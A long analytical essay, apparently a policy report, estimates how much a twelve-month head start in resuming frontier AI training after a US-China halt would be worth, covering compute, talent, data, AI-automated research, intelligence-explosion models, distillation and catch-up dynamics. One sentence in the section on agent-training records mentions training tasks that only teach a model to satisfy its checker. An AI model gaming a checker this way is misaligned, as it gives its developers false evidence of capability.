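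Chinese AI companies would have trouble collecting this revenue. They lack the chips to serve that many new customers, and they give most of their best models away for anyone to run. They also charge low prices. Lang and colleagues found in May that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cost $1.71 per million tokens (the word fragments in which companies meter use), compared with $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Chinese AI companies therefore depend less on sales than on investors and the state. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that MiniMax and Z.AI had expenses two to three times their revenue and that neither expected a profit soon.

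### Researchers

People who train frontier systems want to keep doing so, and during the head start only one of the two states could offer them that work, so some would move. When American policy on embryonic stem cells was uncertain in 2001, Roger Pedersen, a prominent researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, left for Cambridge in England, where the rules were more permissive. AI researchers are at least as mobile. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or now work in a country other than the United States and China. They argue from this that such countries could call their researchers home, though the count doesn't measure how many would go. It does suggest that the United States would risk losing more researchers by waiting than China would,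 because it relies more on staff who have another country to go to. China could also stop key people from leaving, though it would lose some goodwill by doing so.

The effect of a few hundred departures is disputed. The AI Futures Project thinks talent matters much less than compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. In its model of AI systems as researchers, a thousandfold larger workforce speeds up progress only 25-fold. The group concludes that even four times as many researchers would make little difference. But if progress followed a simple power curve fitted to the model's own figures, doubling the workforce would speed up progress by almost 40%, and quadrupling it would nearly double the pace.

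Meta has struggled to reach the frontier despite having ample compute. Epoch AI estimates that its frontier laboratory had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with Anthropic's 1.2 million. Abecassis and colleagues think Meta has struggled partly because it lacks a critical mass of leading researchers. One company is weak evidence, but this case suggests that losing a strong core team could hurt a waiting state more than losing the same fraction of its chips.

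#### What teams forget

Staff who stay can also lose their skills. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories. They found that much of the work relied on judgement that people had acquired by designing and testing bombs alongside more experienced colleagues and had never fully written down. They also studied countries that had help from earlier designs. Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where it was designed, yet the Soviet Union took four years to test its first bomb and Britain five, compared with about three for the original American project. They concluded that if designers stopped working and nobody replaced them, later generations might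 have to reinvent the bomb.

Frontier training relies on similar judgement. When a run on thousands of chips starts to go wrong, engineers have to decide whether to change a setting, return to an earlier saved version or carry on, and some faults appear only at full scale. However, AI developers keep far more written records than bomb designers did, including working code and detailed logs of past runs. They can also practise on small models, which need little compute, as far as any research ban allows. They are therefore likely to lose their skills more slowly than weapons designers, and to relearn them faster.

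The effect of forgetting also depends on how long the halt lasts before the first state resumes. If the first state resumes after three years and the waiting state a year later, their teams will have been idle for three and four years respectively. If most of the skill disappears in the first two years, the fourth year adds little further loss, and both states have to relearn it. The first state's pace, *p* in the formula, would then be below one in its early months, and the waiting state might learn from its published mistakes. If the first state instead resumed after only six months, the same twelve-month head start would leave the waiting state's teams idle for eighteen months, three times as long as the first state's.

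#### The stem cell experiment

The best measurement of what happens when one country restricts its scientists and others do not comes from a 2001 American policy on embryonic stem cell research. These cells, which scientists obtain from human embryos, can develop into any kind of tissue. In August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on stem cell lines that already existed. Research on new lines stayed legal if someone else paid for it. Furman, Murray and Stern explain in an early draft of *Growing Stem Cells* that nobody had anticipated the form of the policy, so scientists could not adjust before it took effect. The policy also made some federal funding available for the first time, since Washington had not funded such research before.

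In the published version, Furman and colleagues measured research that built on the field's founding discoveries by counting later papers that cited those discoveries. They separated American papers from foreign ones, and did the same for comparable discoveries in neighbouring fields that the policy did not affect. A general trend in American biology would have appeared in those fields too, so the policy's effect is the change in American stem cell research, relative to foreign research, that the neighbouring fields do not share. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

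American research fell 35% to 40% below the level expected without the policy. If a shortfall of that size lasted two years, it would equal eight to ten months of normal output. Most of the actual shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003, and American research then recovered. Researchers at elite American institutions and Americans who collaborated with researchers abroad led the recovery.

The shortfall is large given that the policy limited only one source of money, and a ban on frontier training would presumably cut output more. The recovery is less encouraging for a waiting state than it appears, because the funding limits lasted until 2009 and American scientists recovered by working around them. They used private or state money and worked with foreign colleagues. A well-drafted halt would rule out alternative funding, because it would forbid the training regardless of who paid. Foreign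 collaboration might still be possible. If the treaty allowed the waiting state's researchers to join projects in the first state, they could keep their skills and bring home new ones, and the first state would lose much of its advantage in researchers. The study cannot show how fast research returns after a government lifts a ban, which a negotiator would most want to know.

The strongest institutions seem to suffer least from a pause in training. A handful of companies do most frontier training, and they are rich enough to keep their teams on the payroll for a year. A smaller laboratory that has to cut staff would recover more slowly.

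### Data

Developers train on at least three kinds of data, and resuming first affects each differently.

Public text is the largest source of data, but it gives the first state almost no advantage because both states can collect and clean web pages and books throughout the halt. Stanford HAI's report describes OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). Its developers achieved this by removing duplicates and selecting better material. A waiting state could prepare its data the same way without training a frontier model. The first state's new models might produce more useful text, but the waiting state could read that too. Copying from model outputs is part of the separate question of how quickly the waiting state could catch up.

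#### User interactions

When people use an AI system, the company sees what they ask, which answers they reject and where the system fails. Both states would collect these records during the halt, since existing systems would keep running. The first state would also collect records of harder tasks, because people would give those to its newer models.

Whether this becomes a lasting advantage depends on how quickly additional data stops helping. In *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage*, Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright (2023) model competing firms whose products improve as they serve customers. They distinguish learning across users, in which one customer's data improves the product for everyone, from learning within a user, in which the product adapts to one customer. Learning within a user makes people reluctant to switch, because a rival's product would have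 to learn about them from scratch. Learning across users helps the firm with more customers, but how much depends on the shape of the learning curve.

Suppose each company's data triples every year and the waiting state's companies are one year behind, so they always have a third as much. If every doubling of data improves a model by the same amount, the first state's lead stays at about one and a half doublings' worth of improvement for as long as this continues. If additional data starts to help less, and a model with ten billion useful records is barely better than one with three billion, the gap in quality closes even though the waiting state still has a third as much data. Old records may also lose value, because a capable model no longer makes the mistakes they document.

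Recent history fits the flattening curve better. OpenAI had the first hugely popular chatbot and now serves about a billion people, but Anthropic overtook it in revenue. Moonshot, which has far fewer users, released a model in July that trailed the frontier by at most a few months on general tests. Meta fell behind despite having abundant data of its own. Late entrants could also learn from the leaders' published methods and from their models' answers, so their success shows only that a company can reach the frontier without much user data while those sources remain open.

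Long use of one AI model could make customers less likely to switch than they have been so far. A company that lets an AI agent work on its software for a year builds up instructions, permissions and habits around that agent. If only the first state's models were good enough for such work during the head start, some customers would stay with them even after the waiting state's models caught up. This would protect the first state's revenue more than it would improve its next model.

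#### Records from training agents

Developers also train models by having them attempt tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This leaves them with two useful products: a set of tasks, each with an automatic way to check the result, and a record of what the model tried and what worked.

The waiting state could build tasks and checkers in the meantime. Abecassis and colleagues note that expert-labelled data is the most expensive kind and is mostly private, so a well-funded government could make real progress by paying specialists to write and check tasks for a year. It could not legally produce the records, because they come from training a frontier model. They are the only one of the three kinds of data that depends directly on the restart.

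Records of a model's attempts at training tasks may not keep their value for long. A model learns most from tasks at the edge of its ability, and a weaker model's attempts from last year show little about the tasks that matter now. The first state would also learn which tasks produce a generally better agent and which only teach the model to satisfy the checker, and that knowledge would stay useful longer than the records. Developers publish very little about it, so its value is hard to judge from outside.

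### How the inputs compare

These ratings are judgements based on the evidence above. They assume that the first state has a twelve-month head start after a halt of a year or more, and that both states may buy chips and build data centres throughout.

| Input | What the head start adds | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Little: both states can add chips while one waits, and many of the first state's new orders arrive late | Years, but it shrinks as a share of a growing stock |
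| Revenue | Little for the United States compared with existing investment; potentially more for China, if it has the chips to serve new customers | Perhaps a year, since customers can switch |
| Researchers | A moderate amount, and more if key staff emigrate | One to three years, longer if a team breaks up |
| Public text | Almost nothing | Not applicable |
| User interactions | Little, from harder tasks given to newer models | Months for model quality, longer where customers find it costly to switch |
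| Agent-training records | A moderate amount, with very little public evidence | Months for the records, longer for the know-how |

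## Whether AI-assisted research would widen the lead

AI systems that do AI research could widen the first state's lead much more than extra money, staff or data could. If the first state's new systems help build their successors, the state's pace (*p* in the formula) keeps rising throughout the head start. Researchers call the extreme form of this an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less.

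### The feedback loop and its growth law

Suppose a company's AI agents write the code for its experiments. Its researchers get results sooner and find a way to train a more capable system on the same chips. That system takes on more of the research, so the next improvement comes even sooner. Because none of this requires new chips, the cycle can run much faster than a programme of building data centres.

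Two forces push the other way. Easy discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more work, and researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, weigh these forces with a standard equation from the economics of innovation. For the case in which AI does all the research, and with compute written in as in Ord (2026), *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the equation becomes

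growth rate of A = k × C<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>λ − β</sup>

Here A is software quality, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute, C is the amount of compute, and k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much faster discoveries come when the research workforce grows, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the rate of discovery by 2<sup>λ</sup>, but it also makes the next percentage gain 2<sup>β</sup> times harder. Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above one. If r is below one, progress gradually slows.

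Chan and colleagues take their values of r from an earlier study of three subfields of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. But for two of the subfields, the 90% interval extends well below one, in one case to 0.38. Averaging the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does at today's pace, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months.

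That figure probably overstates the speed. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make discoveries 2.6 times as fast, whereas in the usual theory duplicated work keeps λ at or below one. With λ set to one and r unchanged, the 17 months become 23. The estimates of r also come from years when companies' compute grew rapidly, so some of the progress the study attributes to researchers may have come from the extra chips. If so, r would be lower with a fixed number of chips.

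When progress speeds up, a fixed lead in months becomes a growing lead in capability. Suppose two states follow the curve that Chan and colleagues calculate, but one starts 4.5 months after the other. When the later state starts, its rival's software is twice as good. Fifteen months into the process, the rival's software is about seven times as good, although the later state still reaches every level 4.5 months after its rival. If r were below one, the gap in capability would shrink while the gap in months stayed the same.

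Taken literally, the same curve reaches infinity after 19 months. Ord explains that a real process can't do this because the loop advances in steps. Nobody can use a better system until someone has built it. If every step takes at least some minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

The value of a head start also depends on how long each round of model improvement takes. Large training runs can take three months or more, so a twelve-month head start would allow about four. Developers can also improve an existing model with further training, which is quicker. If each round took two weeks, the same head start would allow 26.

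Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two major obstacles: training time and a shortage of compute for experiments. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks developers could plausibly work around both. The compute shortage is the more disputed of the two.

### Whether scarce compute would stop it

Researchers mostly test an AI idea by training a model with it. A million automated researchers sharing today's chips could each run very few experiments, so their progress would depend on how far better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above one, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of compute, but if it is below one, the available compute sets a maximum speed of progress, however many automated researchers there are.

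*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ, a measure of how readily compute and researchers can replace each other, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests the two are readily interchangeable. Using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, the paper found σ = 2.58, which would leave an intelligence explosion possible.

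They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Under this assumption, the price of an experiment rose faster than pay, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra AI researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

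These data can't settle which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had little information on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates of σ would not change, but if the true ratio shifted over the decade, both could be badly wrong. The favourable estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently.

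A value slightly below one might hardly matter, though. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out the maximum speed of software progress on a fixed stock of chips, giving thinking and compute equal weight:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Maximum pace relative to today's |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
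| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

On this scale, a value of 0.89 would allow a pace about 300 times today's. Estimates from the wider economy are lower, roughly 0.45 to 0.87, and would cap the pace at 2 to 100 times today's.

Forethought thinks the true value for AI research is probably between 0.83 and one. Studies of other industries measure what happens when a firm adds workers, but automated researchers would also become smarter and think faster. They could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small models. Forethought considers it implausible that the maximum is below ten times today's pace, but this is an untested judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers.

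Its best empirical argument concerns the experiments that Whitfill and Wu focused on. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not. This is a serious problem for the pessimistic estimate, but it doesn't rule out a bottleneck. The leading companies were also hiring rapidly, and the extra researchers may have made up for fewer large experiments.

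Forethought put the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%. It defined this as software progress equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, in under a year and without new chips.

Even a speedup far below the most extreme forecasts should worry a state deciding whether to wait. If limited compute held the first state to three times its normal pace, it would still make 36 months of normal progress during a twelve-month head start. The compute objection is a good reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts, but it is little reason to think waiting is safe unless σ is close to zero.

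### How much AI research AI systems do now

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person by mid-August 2026. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than the human staff. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, so this figure may not represent all the work that its researchers hand over.

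The company released new figures in November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

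Anthropic's figures show an even faster change. The share of research and development work that its systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies choose what to measure and benefit from looking advanced, but only they can observe the process directly.

None of these numbers measures how much faster AI itself is improving. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind them, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this effect with a training process whose two parts use equal amounts of compute. If AI makes one part need almost no compute, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, and further improvement has to come from the other part. They expect such "growth spurts", and they think self-sustaining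 acceleration is more likely to come first in work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. The first state could then pull far ahead in software while gaining much less in fields that depend on slow experiments.

They also estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises it by 0.065 points. They assume that returns to research are about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. On these figures, the loop sustains itself only if each extra index point makes research at least 15% more productive.

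The actual gain seems to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best available models gained 16 points. Its engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, a compound gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely an overestimate, because people tend to exaggerate such gains and engineering is only part of research.

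This result depends heavily on the assumed returns. If returns were 1.9, the highest estimate Chan and colleagues use, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 8%, and a 9% gain would already be enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones.

Measurements of AI progress also conflict. IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking shows its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. On balance, AI is clearly speeding up parts of AI research, but there is no firm evidence yet that the feedback loop sustains itself.

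AI could automate nearly all AI research before any halt begins, or soon after it ends. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, made a simple forecast in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If a halt began just short of full automation, the first state to resume training might achieve it within weeks, before its rival could respond.

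### Why a halt could make the restart faster

Chips and ideas can accumulate during a halt. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, the United States and China pause software progress from about 2030 but keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises the concern that the extra compute would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal collapsed. The same would be true if the halt ended as planned and one state restarted first.

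In Plan A, compute grows about fivefold a year for three years, or roughly 125-fold in total, which Forethought rounds to 100-fold by 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two tenfold increases would make it about 25 times faster, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040, compute has grown another hundredfold. With four tenfold increases in all, the explosion would be about 625 times faster and take less than a day.

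All three inputs are guesses. One is the scenario's rate of compute growth, which is faster than the present worldwide rate of 3.3-fold a year. Another is that the explosion would have taken one year without a halt, but it might have taken several years or never started.

The most uncertain input is the fivefold gain in speed from each tenfold increase in compute. It corresponds to λ = 0.7 in the growth law, because 10<sup>0.7</sup> is about five. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, which would make the gain 25-fold. If the gain were only threefold, a hundredfold increase in compute would make the explosion nine times faster, so it would take about six weeks.

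The next table shows how long the explosion would take after halts of different lengths. It uses the same fivefold estimate and one-year starting point but varies the other assumptions.

| Length of halt | Compute grows fivefold a year | Compute grows 3.3-fold a year | No new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17 weeks | 23 weeks | 52 weeks |
| 2 years | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 52 weeks |
| 3 years | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 52 weeks |

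The shortest times are the most doubtful. If each step of the loop included a three-month training run, no explosion could finish in two weeks. More chips shorten a run, but only as far as engineers can divide the work among them. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Extra chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so they also ease the compute bottleneck that sceptics cite. If chip-building continued during a halt, it could therefore make possible an explosion that a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented.

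Unused methods would also accumulate. Under Plan A, companies may keep researching algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A state that resumed training could adopt all the forbidden algorithms almost at once, so it would begin with a jump in capability as well as faster progress.

Much research would probably continue even under a strict limit on large training runs. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and the compute used for one kind of training on models of that class fell 59% in a week. Increased training on other models offset about 85% of the fall. A halt that stopped only frontier training would free chips and researchers in the same way, and many would move to smaller experiments that could be useful later. The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose is meant to prevent this.

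Forethought leans towards stopping hardware growth and letting software improve slowly, the reverse of Plan A. Fewer chips would then be available when the halt ended. The main drawback is that adding compute is probably a safer way to make AI more capable, because developers can use large models whose reasoning people can read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Plan A relies on each country being able to destroy the other's data centres if the other breaks the deal.

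### What twelve months would be worth

Suppose two states have equally good systems when a halt ends, and one may restart twelve months before the other. Nothing leaks to the waiting state in that time, and once it restarts, it follows the same path as the first. The table measures the lead in months of progress at the pre-halt pace.

| Case | Lead when the waiting state restarts | Lead three months later |
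|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 12 months | 12 months |
| Moderate acceleration | About 17 months | About 23 months |
| Rapid acceleration, finished within the year | More than 36 months | Possibly very small, if the first state has stopped advancing |

The moderate case follows the curve from Chan and colleagues and assumes that AI can do all the research from the first day. After twelve months, the first state has made about 17 months of software progress and is moving 2.7 times as fast as it was at the start. Its rival then starts at the normal pace, so over the next three months the lead grows by about six months of progress. The rival would still need only twelve months to reach the level the first state had when the rival started, but by then the first state would be much further ahead.

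*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, estimates that such an explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. An explosion must eventually run out of improvements that the available chips can support. If the first state had reached that limit, the waiting state could go through its own explosion and catch up soon after it resumed training, within weeks if it had enough chips.

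A huge lead could therefore be short-lived, provided the first state let its rival restart. In the rapid case, the waiting state would mainly worry about what the first state did in the months between finishing its explosion and the agreed restart date, when it might hold a decisive advantage. Shortening the head start would help little, because if the explosion took two weeks, one month would still be long enough to complete it.

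#### When the states start out unequal

Acceleration tends to favour the state that is already ahead, because it is closer to automating its research. Suppose that when the halt ends, the leader's systems have just become able to do all the research, and the follower is six months behind. If the leader restarts first on the moderate curve, it is about 23 months ahead after a year. If the follower restarts first, it spends six months at the normal pace reaching that threshold and accelerates only for the remaining six. It ends the year about six months ahead, hardly more than it would be without acceleration.

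A compute advantage would widen the difference. If the United States has seven times as much compute as China, and each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, an American explosion would run almost four times as fast as a Chinese one. An explosion that took the United States a year would take China nearly four. China would then not finish within a twelve-month head start, and the United States could restart and overtake it.

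A long halt could remove that protection. If both countries' compute grew a hundredfold, the American explosion would take about two weeks and the Chinese one about eight, so either country could finish well within a twelve-month head start. Letting China restart first would therefore be less risky for the United States after a short halt than after a long one in which both countries kept adding chips.

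## How quickly the waiting state could catch up

A waiting state can learn from what the first state builds, during the head start and after it. Most of the examples so far assume that it learns nothing before its restart date (*d* = 0 in the formula for the lead). That is unrealistic for the United States and China, because China would probably be further behind than it is now if it had to discover everything itself.

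### What the waiting state can use before it may train

The waiting state can use some of the first state's work without training anything. If the first state's companies released an open-weight model, the waiting state could download and run it the same day, unless the treaty also forbade running such models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. But companies can stop releasing open models, and the lag varies. Stanford HAI found that the performance gap between open and closed models reopened in 2025 after briefly closing in 2024.

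Open weights would help a waiting United States more than a waiting China. If China restarted first and its companies kept publishing their models, Americans could run each new one as soon as it came out. If the United States restarted first, its companies would probably keep their best models closed, as they do now. A Chinese government that had negotiated a head start would have a reason to stop its companies from publishing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay from May that argues for a larger American lead, reports that Chinese companies already seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. The shift is incomplete, since Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced two months later, is free to download.

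Stealing a model's files would help the thief as much as publication would, without helping anyone else. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that American companies are far from secure against a determined state, so China might get superhuman systems right after the United States built them. A theft would immediately end the lead in usable models, however long it had been, though the thief would still have to learn how to build the next model. A halt could make theft less likely if companies used it to improve their security.

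Falling costs also help the waiting state, though more gradually. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year on average. The rate was 75-fold a year just after a model first reached the score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the average rate, a state with a seventh of its rival's compute could run as many copies of an equally good system as the rival could have run about nine months earlier.

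That nine-month figure assumes that prices follow the amount of computing needed. Roodman and Bye suspect that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability, so part of the early fall in prices may only reflect shrinking profit margins. The rate of decline also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. Falling costs also help the leader. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance, which makes cheap open models less of a threat to them.

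These are all costs of running an already trained model. The cost of training one matters more for catching up, but the evidence on it is much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows roughly threefold a year. The forum post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues that the compute needed to repeat an old achievement falls far faster, and one participant in the discussion found 16- to 26-fold a year reasonable for benchmark scores, though perhaps slightly high. A follower that had a seventh of the leader's compute and learned every new method immediately could repeat the leader's training run after about 21 months at the threefold rate, eight months at 16-fold and six months at 60-fold. The faster rates fit China's lag better, but China has also had other help.

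### What helps once it trains

The most contested form of help is distillation, or training on a better model's answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an official US warning from September, calls it the core of AI development at six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The agencies say the activity began in late 2024 or earlier and believe it has made development much faster and cheaper.

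The volume is large if the accusations are right. Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, an American think tank. About 28.8 million of them took place in just over six weeks of spring 2026. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. These are Anthropic's own counts, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

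Even an exact count would not show how much the copying helped. On Epoch AI's capability index, China's gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then widened to nine by November, although the alleged copying continued. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire notes that the White House credited Kimi K3 both to data illicitly taken from American companies and to banned American chips in Thailand. If both contributed, ending distillation would remove only part of the help.

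A waiting state could collect answers from the first state's new models throughout the head start and train on them as soon as it was allowed to resume. It might start even earlier by training models small enough to stay under a limit on training compute. Its researchers could also use the new models as assistants, as Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of already doing. The first state could prevent much of this by denying the waiting state access to the models, but it would lose some foreign sales.

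Published methods are harder to assess because nobody tracks where a company got its ideas. The AI Futures Project attributes much of China's progress to distillation and to algorithms that Americans discovered, but doesn't say how much comes from each. A treaty could change this route more than any other. Under the group's Plan A, all AI research would be public, so a waiting state would at least know how the first state had built its systems. Without such a rule, the first state's companies would presumably publish as little during a head start as they do today.

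There is little public evidence on how much frontier know-how moves with staff. If frontier training depends on unwritten judgement, as bomb design did, a few experienced people could teach the waiting state more than many papers could. But during the head start, researchers who want to do frontier training have a reason to move to the first state and stay there. Recruiting them would probably help the waiting state mainly after its own restart, when it could offer them the same work.

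### Gan's model

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines all of these routes into one number. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted to know how long two rivals could sustain a pause, and needed an estimate of how fast a follower would reach a leader that had stopped. The follower advances through its own research at speed *a*. It also closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. If *v* is the leader's speed and G the gap in capability, then

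monthly change in G = v − a − δG

The waiting state learns quickly from the leader when the gap is wide, because there is a lot to copy, and more slowly as it runs out of things to copy. Its own research continues at the same speed throughout.

When the leader halts, *v* is zero. The quantity G + a/δ then shrinks at the steady rate δ, and the follower draws level when it has shrunk to a/δ. Solving for the time this takes gives

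catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

To find values for *a* and δ, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The calculation takes six months as the lag and measures G in months of normal leader progress, so *v* is one. A follower that stays six months behind must progress at the same rate, so a + 6δ = 1. A catch-up time of twelve months then requires *a* to be about 0.20 and δ about 0.13, which means four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from the leader.

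Such a follower takes much longer to catch up than its lag suggests. On the day the leader halts, it moves at the leader's normal pace. Once it has closed half the gap, learning contributes half as much, and its total speed has fallen to 0.6 of that pace. By the end it has only its own research, which moves it at a fifth of that pace. It closes the first three months of the gap in less than four months but takes more than eight to close the last three.

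Gan presents the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates of what either country can do, and no one has measured δ. The four-fifths figure assumes that catch-up takes a year, which is a judgement. It would be 94% if the lag were four months and 58% if it were eight. Scher and colleagues estimate that China would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the lag is six months, that estimate leaves no role for diffusion.

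The value of *a* may also be too low for China. In Gan's fuller version of the model, research speeds up with compute and with the quality of the AI systems that assist it. The follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed when both are equally capable, which is the speed the leader would reach with 1.7% of its compute. China has about a seventh of America's compute. Quadrupling compute doubles research speed in this model, so a seventh would give 38%. The difference may arise partly because China splits its compute among many companies. But if *a* were 0.38 and the lag still six months, catching up with a halted leader would take a little over nine months instead of twelve.

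### What happens to a twelve-month head start

Gan does not consider a staggered resumption, so the results below, which come from applying the simple equation to one, are not Gan's. The calculations use the same two states as before, with one six months behind when the halt ends, and assume a head start of twelve months.

If the leader restarts first and nothing reaches the waiting state in the meantime, the gap grows from six months to 18. Once the waiting state restarts, it has far more to learn than usual, and the gap shrinks back towards six, which is where the follower's speed matches the leader's. The extra twelve months halve about every 5.2 months:

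| Time since the waiting state restarted | Gap | Part of it due to the head start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 11.4 months | 5.4 months |
| 12 months | 8.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |

The assumption that nothing diffuses during the head start is pessimistic. If the waiting state stopped only its own research and kept absorbing the leader's advances at the usual rate all year, say by downloading the leader's models, the gap would grow from six months to just 7.2. In the earlier formula, *d* would be almost eleven months. The actual gap would probably be between 7.2 and 18 months, depending mostly on whether the first state publishes its models and who may use them.

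If the follower restarts first, it needs its entire head start to catch up. At the normal pace it would have finished six months ahead, but it progresses more slowly because its rival has halted and offers nothing new to learn from. Once the former leader restarts at its normal pace, it is three months ahead again after about five months and almost five months ahead after a year.

With a shorter head start, China would remain behind the United States throughout. After a six-month head start, it would still trail by nearly two months. An American government that accepted these numbers could let China restart six months early without losing its lead, but it would be relying on an estimate of China's independent research speed that may be several times too low.

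#### Weaker diffusion and equal rivals

The next table repeats the calculation for other lags and catch-up times. In the last column, the follower restarts first.

| Lag | Catch-up time | Head start halves every | Left of the extra 12 months after a year | Follower's position after going first for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 2.9 months | 0.7 months | Level |
| 6 months | 12 months | 5.2 months | 2.4 months | Level |
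| 8 months | 12 months | 9.5 months | 5.0 months | Level |
| 6 months | 6 months | Never | 12 months | 6 months ahead |

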